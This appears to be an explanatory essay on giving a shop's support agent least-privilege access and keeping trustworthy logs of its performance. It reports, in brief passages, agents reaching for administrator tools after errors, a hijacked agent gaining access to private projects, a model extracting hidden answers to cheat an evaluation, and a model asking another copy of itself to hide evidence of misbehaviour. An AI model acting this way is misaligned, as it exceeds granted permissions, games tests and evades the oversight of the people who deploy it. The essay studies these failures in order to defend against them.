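A policy drafted from an agent's log can grant more than the task needs, because the log includes uses of excess permissions. Suppose the refund tool failed and the agent issued the refund through an administrator's tool, as agents often did in ToolPrivBench. The log would record a successful use of the administrator's tool, so the policy would allow it. An agent that followed a planted instruction would leave the same kind of entry. Drafting the policy from the log can remove permissions the agent never used, but it doesn't distinguish necessary uses from needless ones.

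A policy generated from a short log can grant too little access because the log may omit rare but legitimate needs. If a need arises at random once every $T$ days on average, the chance that it never appears in a 90-day log is $e^{-90/T}$. That is 5% for a monthly need, 61% for one that arises twice a year, and 78% for a yearly one. With a 15-day log, the chance of missing even a monthly need is 61%. If the shop generates its policy in spring, its agent might be unable to handle gift returns during the Christmas rush.

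Logs also have gaps. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, Access Analyzer doesn't identify individual operations for data events, which include activity in Amazon's file storage. It also leaves out the PassRole permission, because CloudTrail doesn't record it. PassRole controls which roles a user can hand to an AWS service, so it can matter a great deal for security. Logs also can't show successful use of a permission the agent never had. An access error may mean that the agent needs the permission, but it may also come from an attack or a mistake by the agent, so AWS tells customers to investigate an error before granting more access.

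AWS treats a policy generated from logs as a starting point. It also recommends a fixed maximum on each agent's permissions, credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, temporary access for unusual operations, and a quarterly review to remove permissions that are no longer needed. If reviewers remove everything unused, the review has the same weakness as the original log, because a permission used only in December will look unnecessary in most quarters. The shop can remove such a permission from the agent's standing set and let the agent request it when needed.

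Parkinson and colleagues would use logs more cautiously. They propose that when an agent has repeatedly asked for the same extra permission over its recent tasks, the software should suggest adding it to the agent's standing permissions and let the owner decide. They point out that frequent use is evidence that the agent needs the permission, but not that it can safely hold it all the time. For example, a support agent that issues refunds every hour may still be safer if it has to get a new permission for each one.

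### Narrowing at each step

The methods so far mostly set permissions before the work starts. Another group of systems checks each tool call as the agent makes it. Progent (2025) applies a policy to every call. It can narrow the policy automatically during a task, but needs approval to widen it. This is sensible because widening the policy wrongly can let an attack through, whereas narrowing it wrongly usually just slows the work. AgenTRIM limits which tools the agent can see at each step, MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy and enforces limits for the task, and Conseca generates a policy for each task.

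In the shop, a system of this kind would handle a broken vase roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts with permission to look up the logged-in customer's orders, and nothing else.
2. It reads the complaint and asks for permission to refund the vase.
3. Software outside the agent checks the shop's records to confirm that the customer bought the vase, what it cost, and that nobody has refunded it already.
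4. The software issues a credential for that one refund, which expires within minutes.
5. The agent issues the refund, and the software withdraws the credential.

If the request fails a check, the software refuses it or sends it to staff. The agent's explanation of why it needs the refund tool does not affect step 3.

Unlike predicting permissions in advance, checking them at each step lets the agent respond to what it discovers, such as a parcel that the warehouse has split in two. However, Noyan argues that a hijacked agent may be able to influence decisions made during the task. A prediction from the original task text avoids this problem, but is still vulnerable to an attacker who writes that text. The two methods can be combined, so that the prediction limits which permissions the task can use and the step-by-step checks decide which of those the agent holds at any moment.

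ToolPrivBench suggests that an agent will often respond to a temporary error by seeking a more powerful tool, which in such a system means requesting access to one. The software should therefore retry the failed tool, or make the agent wait, before allowing such a request. Otherwise, an hour of errors in the payments system could produce many requests for administrator access, each with a plausible explanation.

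People are a weak last check on requests like these. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through, but someone who approves almost everything has little reason to read closely. The software should use the shop's records to decide routine requests and leave staff only the few that need judgement.

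Even a careful system can limit an attack without preventing it. In the simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, the software gave the hijacked coding agent access to eight of its owner's private projects, until the agent's budget was too small to allow a ninth. When the budget ran out, the software withdrew access to all eight, which the agent had held for 11 to 18 minutes each. Nothing leaked, because the software also refused to let the agent publish anything. But the agent could still read the eight projects, and its task required none of them. A stricter limit on which projects the agent could request would have prevented that too.

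These systems also depend on engineering that is easy to get wrong. Every action the agent can take has to go through the software that issues permissions, including actions that use passwords stored in its tools. Credentials have to stop working when the software withdraws them, but in practice there is a delay. Temporary access needs an expiry time from the start because, as Microsoft points out, it becomes permanent without one.

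### Choosing a method for the support agent

The shop has only a few kinds of task, so it doesn't need a trained classifier. Customers can fill in a form before they reach the agent, picking an order and choosing "where is my parcel?", "I want a refund" or "close my account". The choice sets the outer limit on the agent's permissions, and the login determines which customer's data they cover. If the customer's message asks for something else, the limit stays the same until the agent requests more permissions or passes the message to staff. Customers will sometimes pick the wrong option, which causes an under-grant, but the agent can ask them to choose again.

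A company whose staff give an agent hundreds of different tasks has no such menu. It would probably gain more from a classifier like Noyan's, but with an under-grant rate of 21%, about 210 of every 1,000 tasks a day would be interrupted. The company could first run the classifier without enforcing its decisions, record what it would have withheld, and use those cases to improve the list of permissions. This trial wouldn't make the agents any safer, because they would keep their old access until enforcement began.

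Whichever method it uses, the shop can measure both errors on its own tasks. Staff sample past messages, write down the minimum permissions each one needs, and compare them with what the method would have granted. With the mix of messages in the example above, a random sample of 100 would contain only about nine refunds and one deletion, so the shop should sample each kind of task separately. If it finds no under-grants among 100 refunds, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate for refunds is below 3%. It can use the same sample to count how many refunds would have come with permissions they didn't need.

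After that, each time a task stalls, the shop should record why the agent lacked a permission. If a tool was temporarily down, the agent should retry it. If the customer chose the wrong option on the form, the shop can correct the choice for that message. The shop should change the rules only if they did not cover a legitimate need, and even then it may prefer to grant the permission on request.

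## What a log must contain to count as a track record

Experiments suggest that people don't tally results accurately in their heads, so the opinion a manager forms by watching the support agent for a few weeks probably can't replace a log.

### Why impressions aren't enough

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people judge one AI across several tasks. In the study, 240 American adults did three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer next to the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and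 90% on pictures.

Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, before they had seen the AI attempt it. Some carry-over is reasonable, since agents that are good at one thing are usually good at others. But it misled participants in this experiment, because an AI that had just scored 90% would average 45% on the other two tasks, and one that had just scored 30% would average 75%. Participants couldn't have known this, just as a manager who has only watched an agent do look-ups can't know how well it handles refunds.

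Participants also learned slowly. Before each task, they said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer, and the researchers used this to calculate how firmly they held their opinion. Bayes' rule then gives the size of each later change:

$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right in round $t$ and 0 if it was wrong, $m_{t-1}$ is the estimate Bayes' rule gives before that round, and $n_0$ is the number of earlier observations the starting opinion counts for. Someone whose 70% estimate counts for ten observations should lower it by 6.4 points after a failure. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula gave. Of everything Biswas and colleagues measured, participants' beliefs about the AI still best predicted whether they let it answer.

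People distinguish between tasks when the consequences differ. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. Trust fell furthest, to 3.10 out of 5, when the agent had to email a professor, and the students' wish to approve its actions rose to 4.65. They sensibly responded to the consequences of a mistake, which are easier to judge than how often the agent makes one. The students also regretted letting the agent act without showing them the action first, even when they rated the result a success. A log of only successes and failures would not record that regret.

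### The fields of a record

To avoid these errors and several others, the shop needs seven kinds of information about each task:

| Field | What the shop records | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Every task the agent starts, including those it abandons or passes to staff | Counting only finished work |
| Task class | The class, chosen before the agent starts | Moving failures to another class afterwards |
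| Configuration | Model version and settings, instructions, tools and surrounding software | Crediting one agent with another's results |
| Permissions | What the agent held and what it used | Overlooking a correct result reached with needless access |
| Human interventions | Who stepped in and what they did | Crediting the agent with staff's work |
| Outcome | The verdict, who gave it, when, and under which rule | Mixing verdicts that follow different standards |
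| Severity | What a failure cost and whether the shop could undo it | Treating a late reply like a deleted account |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends that engineers also log the information the agent retrieved, changes to its memory, and work it handed to other agents. The shop will want to log memory changes if its agent keeps notes from one customer to the next, because a false note can cause errors in later tasks.

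The permissions field needs to record both the permissions an agent held and the ones it used. A year without a wrongful deletion is no evidence of restraint if the agent never had the deletion tool. If it had the tool and used it only when the task called for it, the log is evidence of *scope adherence*, which is how consistently an agent stays within what a task authorises when it could do more.

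A complete entry for the broken vase might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | No. 4127, opened 3 August 2026 at 14:02, closed at 14:09 |
| Task class | Refund for a parcel damaged in the post, in English |
| Configuration | No. 18: exact model version, high reasoning setting, instructions v12, tools v5, software v3.1 |
| Permissions held | Look up this customer's orders; one refund for this order, up to €38, to the original card, within ten minutes |
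| Permissions used | One look-up; one refund of €38, after a temporary error from the refund tool |
| Human interventions | One: a staff member looked at the photo and told the agent that the vase was broken, not scratched |
| Outcome | Correct, according to a second staff member on 4 August, under refund policy v7 |
| Severity | None |
| Correction | 7 September: wrong, because the warehouse had already sent a replacement. Loss of €38, not recovered |

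In August, "Refund issued, no problems" would have been a fair summary, but it would have left out the help with the photo, and nobody would have changed it in September. The shop's software can fill in most of the entry automatically, so staff only need to add the verdict, the severity and an account of any help they gave.

### Counting every attempt

A list of failures can't show how often an agent fails. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report each disengagement, which is any exit from autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 disengagements over roughly 2.7 million miles, and Zoox reported 58 over about 98,000 miles. Waymo had about four times as many disengagements, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared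 with Waymo's 0.083.

For an agent, the equivalent of miles might be tasks, tool calls or hours of work, depending on the question. The shop should divide refund errors by attempted refunds, and misuses of the deletion tool by the number of tasks in which the agent had that tool. Public collections of AI incidents lack such totals, so Pan and colleagues use them to identify kinds of failure, not to calculate rates. A shop's folder of customer complaints lacks these totals too.

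A log should include abandoned attempts, which are the easiest to leave out. Suppose an agent issues 400 correct refunds and 10 wrong ones, and abandons another 90. It was right in 97.6% of the refunds it finished but only 80% of those it started. The software should open an entry when the task begins, because if it waits until the end, the log will have no record of an attempt in which the agent crashed halfway.

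### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

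| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three horizon estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. METR could compare the three ways of treating these attempts because it had examined how the model reached its results. Nobody could have rescored the attempts from a log that recorded only "passed" or "failed".

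The shop also has to choose whether to count a correct refund as a success or a failure when its agent issued it through an administrator's tool. It should decide this before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to pick the rule that makes the agent look good. Counting these cases as failures fits the definition of reliability better, since that definition rules out unacceptable side effects.

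Handing a task to staff is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues would count an agent's behaviour as reliable if it recognises that it lacks the information to decide and passes the question to a person. That is reasonable for a single refund, but an agent that handed every refund to staff could score 100%. The shop should record "passed to staff" as a separate outcome and note whether the handover was necessary.

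### Logging the help an agent had

A success rate can include many tasks that an agent completed with human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, a human had intervened at least once in over half of the cases. If an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks but has help with over half of those, it completes fewer than 20% alone.

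An agent might have managed more by itself than a count of interventions suggests, because people don't intervene only when the agent needs help. A researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted, or corrected a mistake that the agent would soon have noticed. The log should therefore record what the person did. A shop that wants to reduce supervision needs to know whether its staff have been approving routine steps or telling the agent which refunds to issue.

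### Why the record belongs to a configuration

A log must identify the software the agent ran in as well as the model, because the same model can perform very differently in different software. Companies advertise their results under the model's name, which isn't enough for a track record. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the agent has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for the model with one harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with another.

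The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 96.7% with the second harness, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

People who leave out the harness end up comparing different tests. Much of the launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the Sol score came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI had already found that the older model's score depended on its settings.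 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised its score.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the configuration more systematically. Their agents had to find and operate specialist models for four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA folds. The researchers changed what information the agent received, whether it kept its reasoning, how firmly they told it to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. This gave 432 configurations per task and more than 18,000 runs in total.

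The information had a larger effect than either time or model size. Adding the full refund policy to the agent's instructions might help the shop more than buying a bigger model. But the comparison covers only three models from one family, so switching between very different models could easily matter more than model size did here.

About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration. One good or bad result after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change mattered, and the shop needs many entries for each configuration. Wiedmann and colleagues also found that asking an agent to check its work had little effect on how much it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially. The shop should therefore log the checks the agent made rather than infer them from its instructions.

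The shop can number each configuration and assign a new number whenever anything in it changes, even if the change is a supplier updating the model without renaming it. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid, so the shop has to be able to separate old entries from new ones.

The agent also needs its own login. If it uses a staff member's, the payments system will list its refunds under that person's name. The Singapore report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lists traceable identity directly after least privilege among its principles for managing agents.

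### Late errors and automated graders

Some mistakes take weeks to surface, like the refund for a vase that the warehouse had already replaced. Suppose the agent handles a hundred refunds a month and gets six wrong. Staff find half of each month's errors by the end of that month and the rest during the next. At the end of March, the log contains six errors for January, six for February and three for March. The agent's error rate seems to have halved only because staff haven't yet found the other three errors from March. The shop can avoid this by comparing refunds at the same age, for example by using the verdict 60 days after each refund. It should add corrections as new lines and keep the original verdict, so that it can also see how long errors take to surface.

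Staff can't check everything, so many companies use another model as a grader. OpenAI used one to judge its researchers' tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Leaving out uncertain cases can raise or lower the success rate, depending on how many of them actually succeeded. If a grader marks 80 refunds right, 8 wrong and 12 uncertain, the success rate without the uncertain cases is 91%. The true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 92%, even if the other 88 verdicts are all correct.

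A bad grader can also report a plausible number of failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, and the grader catches 25 of them but also flags 19 correct refunds. Its total of 44 is close to the true 50, even though it missed half the real errors and 43% of its flags were wrong. Staff would notice only if they checked a random sample that included refunds the grader had passed. The log should name the grader and its version, because a new grader can change the measured success rate even if the agent stays the same.

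### Protecting the log and the people in it

The agent must not be able to write or edit its own record, so software outside the agent should write the log. METR says the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by a model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Staff can also have motives to alter the log, for example if they want the agent to take on more work.

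A common way to make edits detectable is to give each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

$H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, called a fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The shop has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else, perhaps with its accountant, because a person who controls the whole log could otherwise recalculate the chain of fingerprints. The method also can't detect entries that were false from the start or never written. The shop can catch some of these by comparing the log with the payments system, since every refund there should have a log entry.

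A detailed log also contains customers' names, purchases and complaints. Pan and colleagues accept that companies may protect sensitive content, provided enough remains to reconstruct what happened. The shop could keep photos and messages in a separate store that few people can open, and put only a reference number in the log entry. If a customer later asks for their data to be deleted, the shop can delete it from the store and keep the task class, outcome and severity in the log. The chain must not include the personal data itself, or nobody could verify the entry after the data is deleted. It can include a fingerprint of the data mixed with a random number. The shop deletes that number along with the data, so that nobody can work out the data by testing likely names against the fingerprint.

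### What European law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop is probably not high-risk, so the shop may have no duty under this article.

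The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications of the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and let the companies using it monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

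A company could record everything Article 12 requires and still not know how often its system was right. The article doesn't require a record of whether each task was done correctly, how many times each type of task was attempted, or how severe the failures were. Its purpose is to let people trace what happened when something goes wrong, and a start time and an input are useful for that.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that when people and AI share the work, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply with the article. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, where a person checked the system, how they cleared up a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, and regulators may require less. These records would cover human interventions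 much better than a list of tool calls does, but to calculate a success rate, a company would still need to judge the outcomes and count every attempt.

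## What a track record can and cannot show

Suppose the shop's log is complete and shows 12 refunds for broken parcels, all correct. The agent's success rate for these refunds is 100%, but it would be rash to expect no errors in the next thousand. The record does rule out some failure rates, and how many depends mainly on the number of attempts.

### What a flawless record rules out

Let $p$ be the agent's true failure rate. If refunds succeed or fail independently of each other, the agent gets $n$ refunds right in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

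$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent that gets more than 22% of refunds wrong would have less than a 5% chance of getting 12 right in a row, so the shop can be fairly confident that its agent is better than that. But an agent that gets 10% wrong would have a 28% chance of the same record.

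For longer records the limit is roughly $3/n$, so dividing it by ten takes ten times as many successes. To show a failure rate below 1%, the shop needs 299 refunds if all are correct and 473 if one is wrong.

### Failures too rare to test for

A few hundred refunds are enough to support a claim of a 1% failure rate, which the shop might accept. For deletions, it might want fewer than 1 in 100,000 to hit the wrong account. Showing that would take about 300,000 deletions without an error, or 82 years at ten a day.

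Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a program that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such strict targets can make sense. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

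Fixing errors as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each further gain took proportionally longer because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. If the shop rewrites its agent's instructions after every bad refund, it will probably eliminate the common errors quickly but learn little about the rare ones.

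Work that comes up rarely but takes little time to test is an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 days of testing could be enough for a program that runs once a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Deletions are somewhat similar. If the shop ran 100 copies of its agent on a copy of its database, and each handled one invented request a minute, it would have 300,000 results in about 50 hours. But the invented requests would have to resemble real ones, and software would need the right account for each to check the results. The shop can generate requests with known answers, but probably not the strange ones that cause the rarest mistakes.

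Engineers can also start from their confidence that a program has no faults, the approach taken in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). If they are 90% confident, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs, and a period without failures raises that confidence. This could work for the short program that enforces the refund cap. Nobody can sensibly claim that a language model is free of faults, so for very rare and very costly failures the shop has to limit what the agent can do.

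Measurement can still be useful for ordinary work. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British Ministry of Defence, says that statistical methods don't suit every program but are valuable for those they do suit. Refunds are a good candidate for measurement because they are frequent and the shop can tolerate a few errors.

### Borrowing evidence from related tasks

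With only ten refunds in a class, the upper limit on the error rate is 26% even if all ten are correct. The shop may have other evidence, such as the same agent's good results on similar refunds. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the ten results.

The shop first describes what it believes about the success rate before seeing any results. A convenient description is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. Each success adds 1 to $a$ and each failure adds 1 to $b$, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the mean is

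$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}$$

A shop that considers every success rate equally likely starts from Beta(1,1), the *uniform prior*. After ten successes in ten attempts, it estimates a success rate of 11/12, or 91.7%. If it starts from Beta(19,1), the same results give 29/30, or 96.7%. The prior affects the range of plausible failure rates even more. The shop can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 24% with the uniform prior, and below 10% with Beta(19,1).

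The shop needs a good reason to start from Beta(19,1), because that prior has a mean of 95% and counts for twice as much as the ten real refunds. It amounts to a claim that the agent's success rates in comparable classes average 95% and typically differ from that by about 5 percentage points. The shop can check this if it has long records for the same configuration on, say, ten other kinds of refund. It has to subtract the differences that luck alone would produce, and can then calculate how much the related records should count:

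$$a + b = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

$m$ is the average success rate across classes, and $v$ is the variance of the true rates. With a spread of 10 points instead of 5, $a+b$ falls to 3.75, so the related classes together carry less weight than four observed refunds, even if each contains thousands of cases. Neither success at order look-ups nor a supplier's claim that its agent is 95% accurate would justify Beta(19,1).

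The shop could also be wrong about which classes are comparable. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that claims about reliability are rarely certain and will continue to depend on expert judgement. One way to allow for a bad judgement is to give Beta(19,1) only half the weight and the uniform prior the other half. This makes borrowing much safer because a few bad results can undo it. If the agent then gets ten out of ten right, the estimate is still 96%. If it gets only seven right, the estimate drops to 71%, compared with 87% if the shop had relied entirely on Beta(19,1). The mixture gives a lower estimate because seven out of ten is almost four times as likely under the uniform prior, so most of the weight moves there.

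### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails at the same few tasks from one that fails at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve additional measures, in four groups taken from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

*Consistency* is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, they run each of $T$ tasks several times, calculate the success rate $\hat p_t$ for each task, and take

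$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat p_1 - 1)^2 + (2\hat p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

If an agent correctly approves a refund request in three of five runs, then $\hat p_t = 0.6$ and its consistency on that task is $(1.2-1)^2 = 0.04$. Its consistency would be 1 if it got the request right every time or wrong every time. Suppose one agent succeeds in three of five runs on every task, and another always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a 60% success rate, but the first has a consistency of 0.04 and the second has a consistency of 1. Once the shop had identified the tasks the second agent fails, it could send them to staff. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would still average 0.2, so low scores need careful interpretation.

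*Robustness* is the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when conditions change, for example when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in a different order, or a customer words a request differently. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 72% when customers rephrase their requests, its robustness to rephrasing is 72/90, or 0.8.

*Predictability* depends on the confidence the agent states. An agent has good *calibration* if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claims 70% confidence for every refund and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so staff can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check.

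*Safety* here covers only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. If it breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it scores $1 - 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Accuracy improved greatly over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on customer service and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. The most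 common rule violation in customer service was getting an amount of money wrong, which is a concern for a shop that wants to automate refunds.

Newer models were better calibrated overall. In customer service, though, all the agents were severely overconfident, and most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had got right.

Current agents are far from perfect, so Rabanser and colleagues argue that they need a separate measure of reliability, though they accept that a model that never makes a mistake would not. The narrow evidence is a better reason for caution than that exception. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and relies on another language model to judge safety. They also acknowledge that engineers traditionally define reliability for a known mix of demands and a clear notion of failure, which open-ended agents lack. The shop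 is in a better position if its task classes are narrow, because it can say what a wrong refund is and count how often each kind of request arrives.

### Ten tasks in a row

Errors compound across tasks just as they do across the steps of one task. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of getting ten in a row right. To have a 95% chance, it would need to get about 99.5% of refunds right. To show that rate, the shop would need a record of nearly 600 refunds without an error.

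An agent's score on a repeated task can vary widely depending on how the attempts are scored. If an agent has a 60% chance of handling a request correctly, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. A customer gets only one attempt, so a demonstration that shows the best of five runs is a poor guide to how well the agent will handle customers' requests.

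### Selected cases and hidden errors

Staff often give an agent the easy refunds first, so its track record overstates how well it would handle all refunds. Suppose 80% of refunds are easy, and the agent gets 98% of those right but only 70% of the rest. Its logged error rate will be 2% while staff give it only easy refunds, but 7.6% if they give it all of them.

The shop can prevent this by choosing refunds for the trial at random, before anyone reads them. If a mistake would be too serious, the agent can record its decision without acting on it while staff settle the case. This shows whether the agent judges the written complaint correctly, but not how the customer would have responded to its questions. If the log already contains some awkward refunds, the shop can give them more weight so that the results reflect the real mix of refunds. Weighting doesn't help if staff kept certain refunds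 from the agent on a hunch that nobody recorded.

Human review can hide an agent's errors too. If the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong and staff correct four out of five mistakes before any money moves, only 2% of the final refunds are wrong. If a manager removed the review because of that 2%, the error rate would rise to 10%. Scoring the agent's decisions before anybody changes them avoids this problem.

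Some mistakes will get past the reviewer as well. To estimate how many, the shop can have two people check the same refunds separately. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $40 \times 30 / 24 = 50$. They found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the two people miss errors independently, but both will tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

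### Failures with a common cause

The limits above assume that each refund is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 30 old complaints, runs each one ten times, and gets 300 correct results. An agent that handles a complaint correctly once will often do so again, so the repeats add less evidence than new complaints would, and the 300 results are not enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

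Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of results by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per complaint and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between complaints. In the GAIA experiments of Mustahsan and colleagues, this share ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At those values, the 300 results are worth between 80 and 38 separate complaints, and the upper limit on the failure rate is between 3.7% and 7.6%. (The adjustment is only approximate for a record without failures.)

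It is therefore better to test more complaints with fewer runs each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as differences between runs. Spreading those runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 reduces the standard error of the average success rate by 68%. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency.

Real failures also cluster. A faulty update to the payments system can spoil fifty refunds in an afternoon, all from the same cause. The shop can count affected days or incidents alongside individual refunds, and wait until the record covers several months. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that Bayesian methods don't need to assume independence. But no method can reveal a common cause that hasn't occurred yet.

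Clustering also weakens the case for having one agent check another. If two agents each approve 5% of invalid claims and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25% of them. If they run on the same model, they may approve mostly the same claims, and the figure could be close to 5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with the same model strongly tended to fail together. Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection to plans for separate teams to write their own versions of an aircraft program. A different model, or a simple check against the order database, is a better safeguard than a second copy of the agent, though even very different checkers may have trouble with the same ambiguous complaint.

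### Changes in the work

A support agent's track record shows how it performed with the customers and complaints it handled. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability measurement from one environment to work out reliability in another. A support agent's environment can change even when the agent stays the same, such as when the shop starts selling furniture or customers start sending photos instead of descriptions.

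The usual remedy is to keep checking a sample of recent work. Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 2%, and the shop investigates whenever it finds four or more errors in a batch of 50 refunds. If the error rate is still 2%, a batch will trigger an unnecessary investigation about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 10%, a batch will trigger an investigation 75% of the time. But if it has only doubled to 4%, the chance is 14%, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed for months. Larger batches would detect it more reliably, but they would require more checking and a longer wait.

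### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An agent's record of issuing correct refunds to honest customers is almost no evidence of how it will handle planted instructions. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left adversarial attacks out of their robustness measures, so those measures don't provide that evidence either.

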